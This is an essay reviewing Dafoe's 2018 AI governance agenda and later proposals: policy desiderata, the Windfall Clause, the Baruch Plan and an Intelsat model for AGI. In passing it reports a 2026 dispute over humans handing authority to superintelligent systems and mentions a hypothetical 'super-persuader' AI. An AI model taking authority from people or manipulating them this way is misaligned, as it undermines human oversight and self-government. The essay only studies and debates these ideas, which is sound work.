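# Ideal governance of advanced AI in Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda and the proposals that followed

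## What the 2018 agenda asks, and whether describing an ideal helps

Ideal governance is the question of which global arrangements for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) people should want if they could cooperate enough to create them. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda for the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, made it one of three clusters of research on how humanity can best get through the transition to advanced AI. Dafoe, a political scientist in the institute's Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already put extreme risks first, and he says little about milder risks.

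The other two clusters are the technical landscape, which covers what AI systems could do, how soon and how safely, and AI politics, which covers how firms, governments, publics and researchers compete and cooperate over those systems. Dafoe explains the division with the example of planning a new city. Engineers have to know the price and strength of steel, and someone has to understand what developers, residents and businesses are fighting over. Someone also has to draw a master plan good enough for the parties to converge on, which is the job of ideal governance.

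The agenda is urgent because of four catastrophic risks. Lie detection, ubiquitous sensors and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule robust. First-strike advantages or sudden shifts of power could cause a great-power war, perhaps a nuclear one. Labs could build broadly superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, and a race would make that likelier. Even if the world avoided these three, competition could slowly force people to trade their values for wealth and power, which Dafoe calls value erosion. He treats all four risks as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, and concludes that building the right institutions is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with them. Institutions could be sufficient even if the engineering problem of making such systems safe proved unsolvable, because they can stop people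 from building them. Much of the rest of the agenda depends on that power.

In 2018, Dafoe estimated about a 10 percent chance that AI capable of radically transforming welfare, wealth or power would emerge within a decade, and a 25 percent chance that it would emerge within two. The figures were median answers from a survey that asked AI researchers when AI would be better than all humans at all tasks, and he warned that the respondents were not known to be well calibrated. In his 2022 chapter *AI Governance*, which opens an Oxford handbook on the subject, he reported 8 and 22 percent from a newer survey about broadly human-level AI.

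Recent forecasts are much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. They also thought that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, 2027 would probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", which roughly means that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team without AI. These forecasts aren't directly comparable with the 2018 survey, because they concern different milestones and come from a handful of forecasters using a model rather than from a survey of a profession. Dafoe's agenda opens with a hypothetical in which a leading lab sees superhuman capabilities in strategic domains 6 to 24 months away. In late 2026, some forecasters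 think this describes the present.

### Reasons for drawing up a plan nobody can yet carry out

The ideal governance chapter takes up four of the agenda's roughly fifty pages, and Dafoe says this research cluster is the least developed, both in his document and among people working on AI governance. His central question is what the world would build together if it could cooperate well enough. The answer would settle what kinds of AI people develop and deploy, who does so, for what purposes and under what constraints.

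Dafoe gives two reasons for asking what ideal governance would look like. People who know what they are trying to achieve can steer events towards it, and rivals who share an appealing picture of the outcome can coordinate on it. The second reason relates to his chapter on AI politics, which lists conditions that make international cooperation more likely. One is enough prior consensus on what an agreement should look like, which is easier to reach when the agreement is simple, appealing and stable. Dafoe thinks AI does badly on this condition. He also thinks agreements on AI would be hard to verify and tempting to break, and that a cheat could do the others serious harm. Work on ideal governance could help build the consensus in advance.

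Dafoe's 2022 chapter gives a rough sense of how much harm a failure to coordinate might do. It models the race for powerful AI as a war of attrition, in which two players keep raising the level of risk until one gives up. Under standard assumptions, each player can expect a loss equal to a third of the prize's value to them. Suppose a leader thinks victory is better than the status quo by the same amount, *V*, that nuclear war is worse. A probability *p* of nuclear war is then an expected loss of *pV*. Setting this equal to *V*/3 gives *p* = 1/3, so a perfectly rational leader might run a one-in-three risk of nuclear war. The model assumes that both sides understand the game. Dafoe expects real leaders to do worse, because they may be overconfident or care about winning for its own sake.

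Why do this work before anyone can cooperate on such a scale? Dafoe's first answer is that today's governance problems overlap with the later ones. The differences lie in whose interests count, whether the body in question has to compete in a wider military and economic struggle, and how much is at stake. A sufficiently good model could even serve as a "beacon" out of rivalry, and then, he writes, the problem "reduces to one of sequencing". (That "reduces" is optimistic.)

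The second answer is that some commitments, such as a promise to share the wealth that AI creates, are easier to make now than they will be later. People discount the distant future, an extra billion means little to someone who already has many, and nobody yet knows who the winners will be. A firm or country that signs today gives up part of a fortune it may never have, and in exchange it gets insurance against someone else winning everything. Once the winner is known, it no longer needs that insurance and so loses this reason to sign.

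### What it takes to reassure the powerful

Dafoe wants proposals to be incentive-compatible with powerful stakeholders, meaning that each should do better by taking part than by refusing or cheating. He does not expect a good plan to be adopted on its merits alone, because some states, firms and elites have the power to block, leave or sabotage an arrangement. He adds two conditions through the example of an international AI coalition. The publics and leaders of member countries need mechanisms that assure them the coalition is governed well, and outside parties need credible signs that it does not threaten them.

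The conditions can conflict. A pact may suit every government that signs it and still frighten those left out, increasingly so as the pact becomes more capable. Inspections help only up to a point. Dafoe's 2022 chapter describes a tradeoff familiar from arms control, in which a country has to reveal enough about what it is building to reassure its rival, but some of what it reveals may make the country easier to attack.

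Shifts in power over time make the problem worse. Dafoe (2020), in the essay *AI Governance*, notes that they create commitment problems that can end in war. A country that expects to become far stronger can promise restraint, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it is stronger. Its rivals can foresee this and may prefer to act while they still can. The philosopher William MacAskill addresses this fear in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (August 2025). He suggests that the United States find ways to commit itself credibly to sharing the benefits of AGI (artificial general intelligence, here AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks) and to respecting other countries' sovereignty afterwards, so that they feel less need to race. Making such a commitment credible would be hard. MacAskill himself warns that even democracies could well turn autocratic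 once their economies and armies no longer depend on human labour, in which case a promise made by the current government would be weak evidence of how a later one would act.

So reassurance has to come more from how an arrangement is structured than from anyone's good intentions. Dafoe therefore asks about the constitutional details of institutional design, namely who may decide what, under which conditions and by what voting rules, and who receives which information. His 2020 essay uses the term "constitution design" for the narrower question of how the developer of a superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field) should institutionalise control over it and share its bounty.

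### Security against autonomy

The rest of the chapter has three parts. In "Values and Principles" Dafoe asks what publics, cultural groups, AI researchers, elites, governments and corporations want from AI, and how to mediate when they want different things. People are still finding out what they value, so he looks for principles that would "learn with us" and prevent large mistakes in the meantime. He points to a list he wrote with Nick Bostrom and Carrick Flynn of desiderata, or properties that a good policy should have. He then reduces the question to two principles that he sees as in tension: security, which covers AI safety and the stabilization of dangerous technology, and autonomy, which covers freedom, continuity and sovereignty.

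How severe the tension is depends on technical facts. If only a handful of enormous data centres could ever produce a catastrophic system, inspectors could watch those and leave everyone else alone. If a small team with ordinary hardware could do it, security would require someone to watch every small team, on every state's territory, and have the means to stop it. We can't judge how much people and states would have to give up for security without knowing which case holds, so this part of ideal governance has to wait for research on the technical landscape.

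"Institutions and Mechanisms" treats the same tension as a design problem. Stabilization means measures that stop dangerous AI development or use. Dafoe thinks it may require central control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and a ready ability to shut them down. Several cooperating powers might achieve this, or it might require concentrated authority. He therefore asks what the "least infringing" workable arrangement would be, and which AI capabilities could make it possible.

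But Dafoe also expects pervasive surveillance and concentrated power to make totalitarianism robust, so a remedy for one of his four risks worsens another. He recognizes this and wants institutions that resist "drift and hijacking" toward either totalitarian capture, in which a few people seize the institutions, or a tyranny of the majority, in which most people use them lawfully against the rest. He lists safeguards against both that countries already use: free elections, protected political speech, independent courts, divided and limited powers, constitutional rights, and federalism. He advises the field to recruit and learn from political scientists, who have studied these safeguards at length.

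One newer device, "proportional chances voting", shows how hard it could be to transfer ideas from political science to AI. Philosophers proposed it to settle what one person should do when torn between ethical theories. If 70 percent vote for a measure, a lottery passes it with a probability of 70 percent. The majority then has a reason to bargain with the minority, because every convert improves its odds, and a tyranny of the majority becomes much harder. But if the vote were on deploying a dangerous AI system, a reckless faction of 5 percent would have a 5 percent chance of getting its way, and over twenty independent votes it would have about a 64 percent chance of winning at least once. A rule that protects minorities well in ordinary politics can be intolerable when a single bad decision is irreversible. Dafoe's advice to borrow from political science is sound, but anyone who follows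 it will have to check each device against stakes that its inventors did not have in mind.

The last part, "Positive Visions", is a single paragraph. Dafoe does not expect the institutional work to yield a simple answer soon, and in the meantime he wants a simple, widely appealing picture of what everyone stands to gain. He argues that if safe AI brings vast benefits and unsafe AI vast harm, it is foolish to sacrifice safety by squabbling over relative gains. A footnote suggests the name "Paretotopia", after "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that leaves some people better off and nobody worse off.

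The argument works for actors who care about how much they have, but a Paretotopia offers little to those who care about having more than others, as great powers often do. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey, makes the same assumption explicit. It states that abundance dampens conflict only if actors value absolute gains over relative position, and that goods like status stay zero-sum however rich everyone becomes.

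### Whether ideals do any good

Cold War liberals such as Karl Popper associated blueprints for a perfect society with violence and the Soviet Union, and their worries apply fairly directly to AI governance.

One worry is that ideals suppress pluralism. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick listed many people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Emma Goldman, and wondered whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. The usual reply is that an ideal can describe institutions without prescribing how people live, or that freedom can itself be the ideal. This answers the objection as stated, and Dafoe's chapter is about institutions in this sense, but it doesn't eliminate coercion. The 2026 survey discusses pluralist futures in which anyone may leave a community they dislike. It observes that these exit rights need an enforcer strong enough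 to uphold them against anyone, and that nobody can leave the enforcer's control, so security and autonomy still conflict.

A related worry is that describing an ideal vividly makes people careless about how they reach it. Defenders answer that an ideal is a provisional target, which people may revise when they think of something better, and that imagining one can sharpen judgement as a thought experiment does. This is true enough for an essay, but much less reassuring for an agency with the power to halt every AI project on Earth, because whoever runs the agency may not want to revise the ideal. The reply then holds only if the arrangement includes rules for amending it and someone outside the agency can invoke them.

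Describing an ideal might demotivate people by showing how far away the goal is, and fear of extinction may motivate more people than hope does. Defenders of describing ideals cite the founders of Silicon Valley companies and Al Gore's speeches about a planetary information network, but these anecdotes show at most that visions motivate some people. The effect on motivation matters less than it seems, because Dafoe wants a vision mainly to help rivals converge, and it can do that without inspiring the public.

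A description of ideal governance does need to look sane to officials, and here the sceptics have a better argument. Any accurate picture of a world with very advanced AI will be strange. A learned monk of a thousand years ago would have found a secular democracy, with women in its parliament and lending at interest throughout its economy, close to unintelligible. If AI changes society as much again, a faithful description of a well-governed future will seem just as strange to people today. Defenders can turn to more immediate subjects, such as the future of work or the charter of an AI company, but AI governance researchers already study those. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends in detail how the United States and China should delay superintelligence until 2040. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter wondered who such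 documents are for, and suspected that much of it is too "out there" to persuade policymakers. Strangeness doesn't undermine Dafoe's first reason for ideal governance, because a strange goal can still guide the people who hold it, but it seriously weakens his second.

The remaining objection is that ideals cannot guide action when nobody knows how AI will develop. Dafoe himself argued in a 2020 essay that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail". He cites the history of nuclear weapons as evidence. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control, yet the attempts to establish it in 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, bargains over Eastern Europe and the quirks of a few negotiators. Dafoe still thinks planning is worthwhile, because people who have tried to write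 a plan are better prepared when one is needed. He guesses that about 80 percent of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the written product, such as expertise, credibility and a larger field.

*AI 2040* offers a small test of whether a goal can outlast the schedule attached to it. In its scenario, superintelligence would have come in 2030 without government action. Four months after publication, members of the same group were forecasting superhuman AI researchers for 2027, which leaves much less time for diplomacy. Lifland and colleagues kept the goal, roughly as Dafoe would have predicted, and still call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

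Stating an aim can also distinguish policies that otherwise look alike. Two people may both want AI to improve working life, one by having it take over dull tasks and the other by ending the need to work at all. The first should favour systems that work alongside people and the second a universal basic income, but neither can know which to favour until they have specified their aim. This seems to be the defenders' most successful reply, but it only helps with choosing a goal, not with working out how to reach it. *Mapping Positive Visions* finds that most visions lack a theory of transition. They describe the eventual outcome but skip the dangerous period in which AI is advancing, institutions for coordination are incomplete and it is unsettled who will hold power. Dafoe called this the problem of sequencing.

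Eight years after the agenda, there is still little work on ideal governance. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, found more organised work on characterising the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes*, an account of a 2025 meeting, describes the best available plan as "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

MacAskill responds to the dispute by proposing a less ambitious goal. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he rejects utopias because nearly every past one looks dystopian to later generations. He also rejects what Popper called piecemeal engineering, solving the most urgent problems one at a time, because the transition to superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once and someone has to decide which come first. He proposes "viatopia" instead, an intermediate condition from which a society can be expected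 to reach something close to the best possible future, even though nobody in it yet knows what that future looks like. He borrows John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever else they want, and proposes some for whole societies: material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade, and very low levels of catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction well, such as keeping many futures open and letting better arguments win over time.

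MacAskill's list answers the objection that describing an ideal fixes an end state. It also handles pluralism fairly well, since people with quite different ideals could want everything on it. It is less useful for deciding what to do. MacAskill faults the piecemeal approach because it doesn't settle whether to speed AI up, for the cures and wealth, or slow it down, for wisdom and security. But his own list, which he calls provisional, includes both abundance and low catastrophic risk, and he does not say how much of one to give up for the other.

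## Which values should count for more: the desiderata of Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn

The list of desiderata in Dafoe's 2018 agenda comes from *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), whose first version dates from 2016. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn assume that superintelligence will arrive this century and ask what a good policy for the transition would look like. They don't defend the assumption, and they invite readers who reject it to treat the rest as an intellectual exercise.

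Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask how superintelligence should change the priorities a person already has, whatever those are. Papers on ideals usually handle disagreement about what is good by instead defending one ethical theory, or by assuming several in turn and working out what follows from each.

In their notation, *X* is the weight that a view gives to a goal today, *Y* is the set of special circumstances that superintelligence would bring, and *f*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*X*) is the weight that the same view should give the goal in those circumstances. Suppose a social democrat gives economic equality 8 out of 10 and a libertarian gives it 2. If *f* adds 1, they end up at 9 and 3. They disagree as much as before, but both now want policy to move in the same direction, and that is enough to support a recommendation. The function can also be more complicated. Some kinds of inequality might stop mattering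 in a very rich world while others, perhaps inequality of power, come to matter more. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn call this a "vector field", a mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. Here the points are political views and the arrows are the changes each view should make.

The method is useful only if the arrows follow a pattern. If every ideology reacted to superintelligence in its own way, *f* would be a lookup table and would yield no general recommendations. Superintelligence might also give *A* more reason to harm *B*, and *B* more reason to harm *A*, but Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn exclude this pattern because nobody wants a general policy of attacking each other more. The exclusion is ethically sensible, but it means the method ignores some of the motives that a proposal must address to satisfy powerful stakeholders.

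### The twelve desiderata

| Group | Special circumstance | What should count for more |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Technology could advance very far, very quickly | *Expeditious progress*: the world reaches safe superintelligence, and people get the benefits soon |
| | AI could destroy humanity | *AI safety*: developers have affordable safety techniques and conditions that encourage caution |
| | Failures to coordinate could be catastrophic | *Conditional stabilization*: if only drastic measures would avert catastrophe, someone takes them in time |
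| | Change could outrun institutions | *Non-turbulence*: political systems keep order and adapt |
| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk | *Universal benefit*: everyone gets a share of the gains |
| | Enormous growth makes generosity cheap | *Epsilon-magnanimity*: cheap and widely acceptable goods get a small guaranteed share |
| | Wealth and power could shift abruptly, and nobody knows to whom | *Continuity*: institutions stay stable enough for bargains to hold, and shifts are no larger than necessary |
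| Population | Digital minds might be able to suffer | *Mind crime prevention*: nobody mistreats sentient digital minds |
| | Digital minds could multiply very fast | *Population policy*: societies coordinate the creation of new beings |
| Process | The problems are new, deep and technical | *First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding* |
| | Events could move faster than treaties | *Speed and decisiveness*, or the ability to slow AI down |
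| | Old principles may stop working | *Adaptability* of rules, norms and laws |

Dafoe's 2018 agenda leaves the two population entries out of its own list. Mind crime could happen by accident, because training a machine learning system often creates large numbers of agents, and nobody knows how sophisticated an agent has to be before it can suffer. It would also be easy to miss, since a program has no face and may have no way to show distress.

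Population policy affects elections because, if digital minds could vote, one of them could gain power by copying itself. Bostrom and colleagues see three options: deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new voters, or let voting power go to whoever can pay for the most copies. One version of the first option would make votes heritable, so that a voter who creates a copy has to split its vote with the copy. The agenda's shorter list is probably easier to show to officials, but a constitution for a world with superintelligence is seriously incomplete if it doesn't settle who counts as a voter.

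### Three arguments for sharing

The allocation desiderata rest on three arguments, which are meant to move people who start from very different views of inequality.

Anyone who builds superintelligence imposes some risk on everybody else. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She is exposed to the danger too, so fairness requires that she share in the gains if things go well. They generalise this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers should consider compensating people for bearing a risk when nobody could compensate them for the harm itself, for example because they would be dead. Even libertarians who dislike redistribution may accept this, since they usually object to endangering people without their consent.

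The paper doesn't specify how large her share should be, but its argument implies a rough minimum. She receives her share only if there is no disaster. If disaster has probability *p* and she would lose *L* in it, the gamble is worth taking only if her gain *G* in the good outcome satisfies (1 − *p*)*G* ≥ *pL*. At a 10 percent risk, *G* must be at least a ninth of *L*, so a token payment would not be enough if *L* is the rest of her life. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn warn against applying the principle too strictly, because charging innovators for the risks they impose on others without crediting them for the benefits would discourage useful experiments.

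The insurance argument starts from people's ignorance of how they will fare. Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they did not know their own place in society. With AI, part of this ignorance is real. Each extra dollar matters less to people than the last, so most should want the kind of insurance that Dafoe sees in early promises to share wealth. Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none, even though the expected number of lives is one in both cases. The reasoning therefore supports basic rights as well as shared wealth.

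However, the argument is about typical individuals, and the people whose agreement matters most may not be typical. A political leader or founder who has spent a career seeking power may value each further gain at least as much as the last.

Epsilon-magnanimity is named after the letter mathematicians use for a very small positive number. Many good things would be cheap for a sufficiently large economy, and the only objection to them is their cost. The paper's main example is a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for each of 7.6 billion people, or $304 trillion a year. This would be 5 percent of world output if output were about $6,000 trillion. In 2017 output was $81 trillion at market exchange rates and $128 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries, so the economy would have to become roughly 50 to 75 times larger, which is about six doublings. Output per person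 has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings take two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that after human-level AI arrives, in the form of emulated human brains, the economy could double every year or even every month.

In such an economy, an extremely rich state could give everyone on Earth an excellent life with 0.1 percent of its income, while a poor state giving away the same share would change little. Raising the rich state's share to 1 or 10 percent would make much less difference than cutting it to zero. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn therefore want policy to minimise the chance that generosity falls to zero, even if that somewhat lowers its expected level.

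This works only for wants that a limited amount of money can satisfy and that nobody opposes on other grounds. It won't satisfy a state that wants to outrank its rival. It is also compatible with almost any distribution of power. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn accept in a footnote that a single all-powerful actor could deliver an epsilon-magnanimous future if it were slightly generous. That is little reassurance to everyone else, who would live well only as long as an actor they could not remove allowed it.

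### The Windfall Clause

Dafoe and Flynn later helped develop the case for sharing into a proposed contract, set out in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). AI firms would commit in advance to donate part of their profits if those profits reached roughly 1 percent of world output or more, a level no company has ever reached. The paper's illustrative schedule works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band of profit. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *windfall clause* credits Bostrom with the original idea.

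| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Apple would have owed nothing in 2018, when its profits were about 0.06 percent of world output. Suppose a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion (about $24 billion), and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion a year, a little under 10 percent of its profit.

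That is a huge donation, but spread over 7.6 billion people it comes to about $64 each. The $40,000 income from the earlier example would take 5 percent of world output, and on this schedule a firm would owe that much only if its profits were about 16 percent of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine any firm passing 10 percent. Several medium-sized firms would also pay less in total than one giant with the same combined profits, because the rates rise with each firm's profits. The clause could fund a good deal of relief, but a guaranteed income on that scale would need taxes or much steeper rates.

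A firm would sign mainly because the promise costs little today. If a firm has a 1 percent chance of reaching the 2060 case and discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the promise has an expected present cost of about $650 million, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. In return the firm might get public goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk that governments expropriate it. These reasons are separate from the insurance argument. The clause insures the public against the firm's success, but a signatory that loses the race collects nothing under its own promise. The expected cost rises with a firm's chances of winning, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues regard the project as urgent. They consider asking likely winners to commit to smaller payments. That might keep the leaders willing to sign, but it would collect least from the firms most likely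 to owe anything.

Enforcement is the obvious worry, with trillions of dollars at stake. A firm could book its profits in a subsidiary, but the clause can bind the parent and count the profits of the whole group. It could pay the money out to shareholders first, but company law allows dividends only from what remains after liabilities, and a binding clause would be a liability. It could also sell its AI to a firm that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the AI was worth. This seems right if the windfall is already expected when the firm sells. But a firm that sold years earlier, when buyers gave the technology only a small chance of success, would get a much lower price. Most of that price might fall in the 1 percent band, and the eventual windfall would go to a buyer not bound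 by the clause.

A firm might also refuse to pay. In a shorter conference version with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) concede that the clause probably cannot solve this problem alone. A contract depends on a court that can enforce it, and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn take seriously the possibility that the first developer of superintelligence could determine the whole future. The clause would therefore be hardest to enforce against such a developer, when it is most needed. O'Keefe and colleagues also accept that taxation might be better overall. They argue for the clause because persuading individual firms is easier than winning political majorities, and because most taxes stay in the country that collects them, while a windfall fund could pay people anywhere.

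No leading AI company appears to have signed the clause by late 2026, although they all say they share its aim. Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) quotes commitments to benefit humanity from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The closest parallel is a fund that Anthropic announced in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will commit 5 percent of its shares if stockholders approve, and its board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. This resembles a variant that O'Keefe and colleagues suggested, in which a firm hands over shares once its profits or value pass a threshold.

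The fund starts paying out long before any windfall, which improves on a promise about 2060, but it is much less binding in other respects. Anthropic's board decides what to add, and the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. The windfall clause instead makes an outside distributor party to the contract, so that somebody can demand the money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not yet disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive its support.

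### When the desiderata conflict

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn want a strong proposal to satisfy all twelve desiderata to a high degree, but they do not rank them. This is a serious gap, because some of the desiderata conflict. The method gives the direction in which each one should move policy but not how much weight it should get, and without weights, conflicting desiderata can't be combined into an overall judgment.

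Conditional stabilization causes the most trouble. It might require a "singleton", meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can defeat any threat to its own supremacy, or it might require intensive global surveillance or strict suppression of dangerous knowledge. Although the word "conditional" suggests that none of this need happen unless disaster is otherwise certain, somebody has to build the surveillance system or acquire the decisive advantage before anyone knows whether it will be needed. Other states would have reason to fear that capability even if nobody ever used it. This is another case of the tension between security and autonomy. Conditional stabilization also conflicts with continuity, which is supposed to prevent unnecessary concentrations of power, and with the wide spread of power that the insurance argument recommends.

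Continuity is also a harder test for the method than Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn acknowledge. They recommend it to anyone who dislikes concentration on moral grounds or expects to lose from a reshuffle, but someone with almost nothing has less to fear from one. They concede in a footnote that if everyone swapped places at random, people who started out poor would gain on average at the expense of today's elites. They reply that those who favour redistribution on unselfish grounds usually want a more equal society, not one where a few of the poor trade places with the rich. That is true, but the method is meant to cover private interests as well as ideals, and the interests of rich and poor conflict here. Continuity reassures the powerful, who could otherwise wreck an arrangement, but it gives much less to the people at the bottom, who have to rely on universal benefit and epsilon-magnanimity.

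The process desiderata raise the question of who should decide. Bostrom and colleagues give three main reasons for letting people take part in politics. Participation brings in more information, makes sure decisions reflect many interests, and may be good in itself. A superintelligence might undermine the first two reasons if it knew more than the public and could predict everyone's preferences without asking. The third might survive, or people might come to think it "quaint and perverse" to insist on taking part when doing so only makes things worse. Bostrom and colleagues offer this as an illustration of how norms might need rethinking, and make no recommendation.

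In November 2026 a version of this question became a public dispute. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in favour of handing "life-critical" decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had spoken publicly against giving up human control. Anthropic answered that Amodei has often advocated human control and that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

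Amodei called the suggestion that he wants people to surrender their free will absurd. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or people's right to govern themselves, as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of adopting slogans about human control while building much the same products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

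In the desiderata paper's terms, Amodei is defending the third reason for political participation and holding that no gain in competence can outweigh it. This position is clear, and it ranks values that the paper leaves unranked. The distinction between tasks and government is harder to maintain. Mills points to a 2024 essay in which Amodei imagined, as one possibility, an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, which is much closer to governing than driving a car is.

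Amodei's proposal to keep AI subject to democratic processes also depends on voters still being able to make up their own minds. Bostrom and colleagues worry about a "super-persuader", an AI skilled enough to talk almost anyone into almost anything. They suggest that a person's consent might then count only if that person had a qualified AI adviser. If the same holds for elections, a vote on how much authority to give AI would be legitimate only if the voters already had some AI they could trust.

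## A jointly owned project: MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

The desiderata describe what a good arrangement should achieve but not who should run it. In his chapter on AI politics, Dafoe describes four kinds of third party, from weakest to strongest, that might hold rivals to an agreement. A standards agency would define what counts as safe AI. A body like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency would also verify compliance and authorise states to punish violators. A stronger body could itself enforce the agreement. The strongest would have a monopoly on the dangerous technology and be sufficiently independent of the great powers. Dafoe thinks the standards agency is feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, and warns that all four, especially the monopoly, would need careful design to assure powerful actors.

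*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which Dafoe co-authored, sorted the options by function instead. It proposed a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to develop AI or buy access to it for many countries, and a joint project for safety research. None of these could coerce a great power. The strongest body on Dafoe's list appears only as a precedent for the Collaborative, which would spread access to AI and might offer it as a reward to countries that accept regulation. Ho and colleagues recognise that an AI system powerful enough to make joining worthwhile may be too dangerous to share widely.

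### The atomic precedent

Governments once seriously discussed a monopoly of this kind. In March 1946 a committee of the US State Department, advised by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and others, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own the world's uranium and run every facility with military uses. It would spread its plants among countries so that no state would be left with everything if the arrangement collapsed.

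The financier Bernard Baruch turned this into the official American proposal three months later, with important changes. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe a "hidden U.S. veto" in his version. The Soviet Union would begin by revealing its atomic resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until late in the process, so Washington could learn what it wanted and then withdraw, having given up little. A Soviet physicist who advised his country's delegation expected any controlling body to be "in reality, probably… American".

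Baruch's team concentrated on abolishing the formal veto in the UN Security Council. Critics at the time pointed out that this hardly mattered, because if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better negotiating would have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb, and any inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence. The episode suggests that voting rules may matter less for reassuring a rival than the order in which each side makes concessions and who holds the technology if the agreement fails.

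### Why a satellite network

MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar take their model from a more successful case, Intelsat (the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization), which built and ran the first global satellite communications network. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), they argue that the usual comparisons, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, don't reflect that AGI will probably be used mainly for commerce. They present Intelsat as a complement to those models and don't claim it is clearly better, although MacAskill later called it his preferred model.

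The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone. It took on partners because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and because the likely alternative was a monopoly owned by the telephone company AT&T that would have served mostly rich countries. Congress passed the founding law in August 1962. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Intelsat launched a satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

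Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 percent, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts, needed only 8.5 percent beyond the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

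The allies accepted American dominance partly because the agreements were temporary. The definitive agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent and moved management away from the American company that had run the system. Everyone had expected the American lead to shrink, so the allies could count on a stronger bargaining position later. With AGI the lead might grow instead, and MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States would then be less willing to trade away later influence. Intelsat never had to solve this commitment problem, which worried Dafoe in 2020.

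AGI would also matter far more to armies than communications satellites did, which makes sharing it harder. But the United States now depends on its allies for the most advanced chips, which require machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories run by TSMC in Taiwan. Allies could therefore ask for more than Intelsat's members got, though the negotiations might take longer.

### The design

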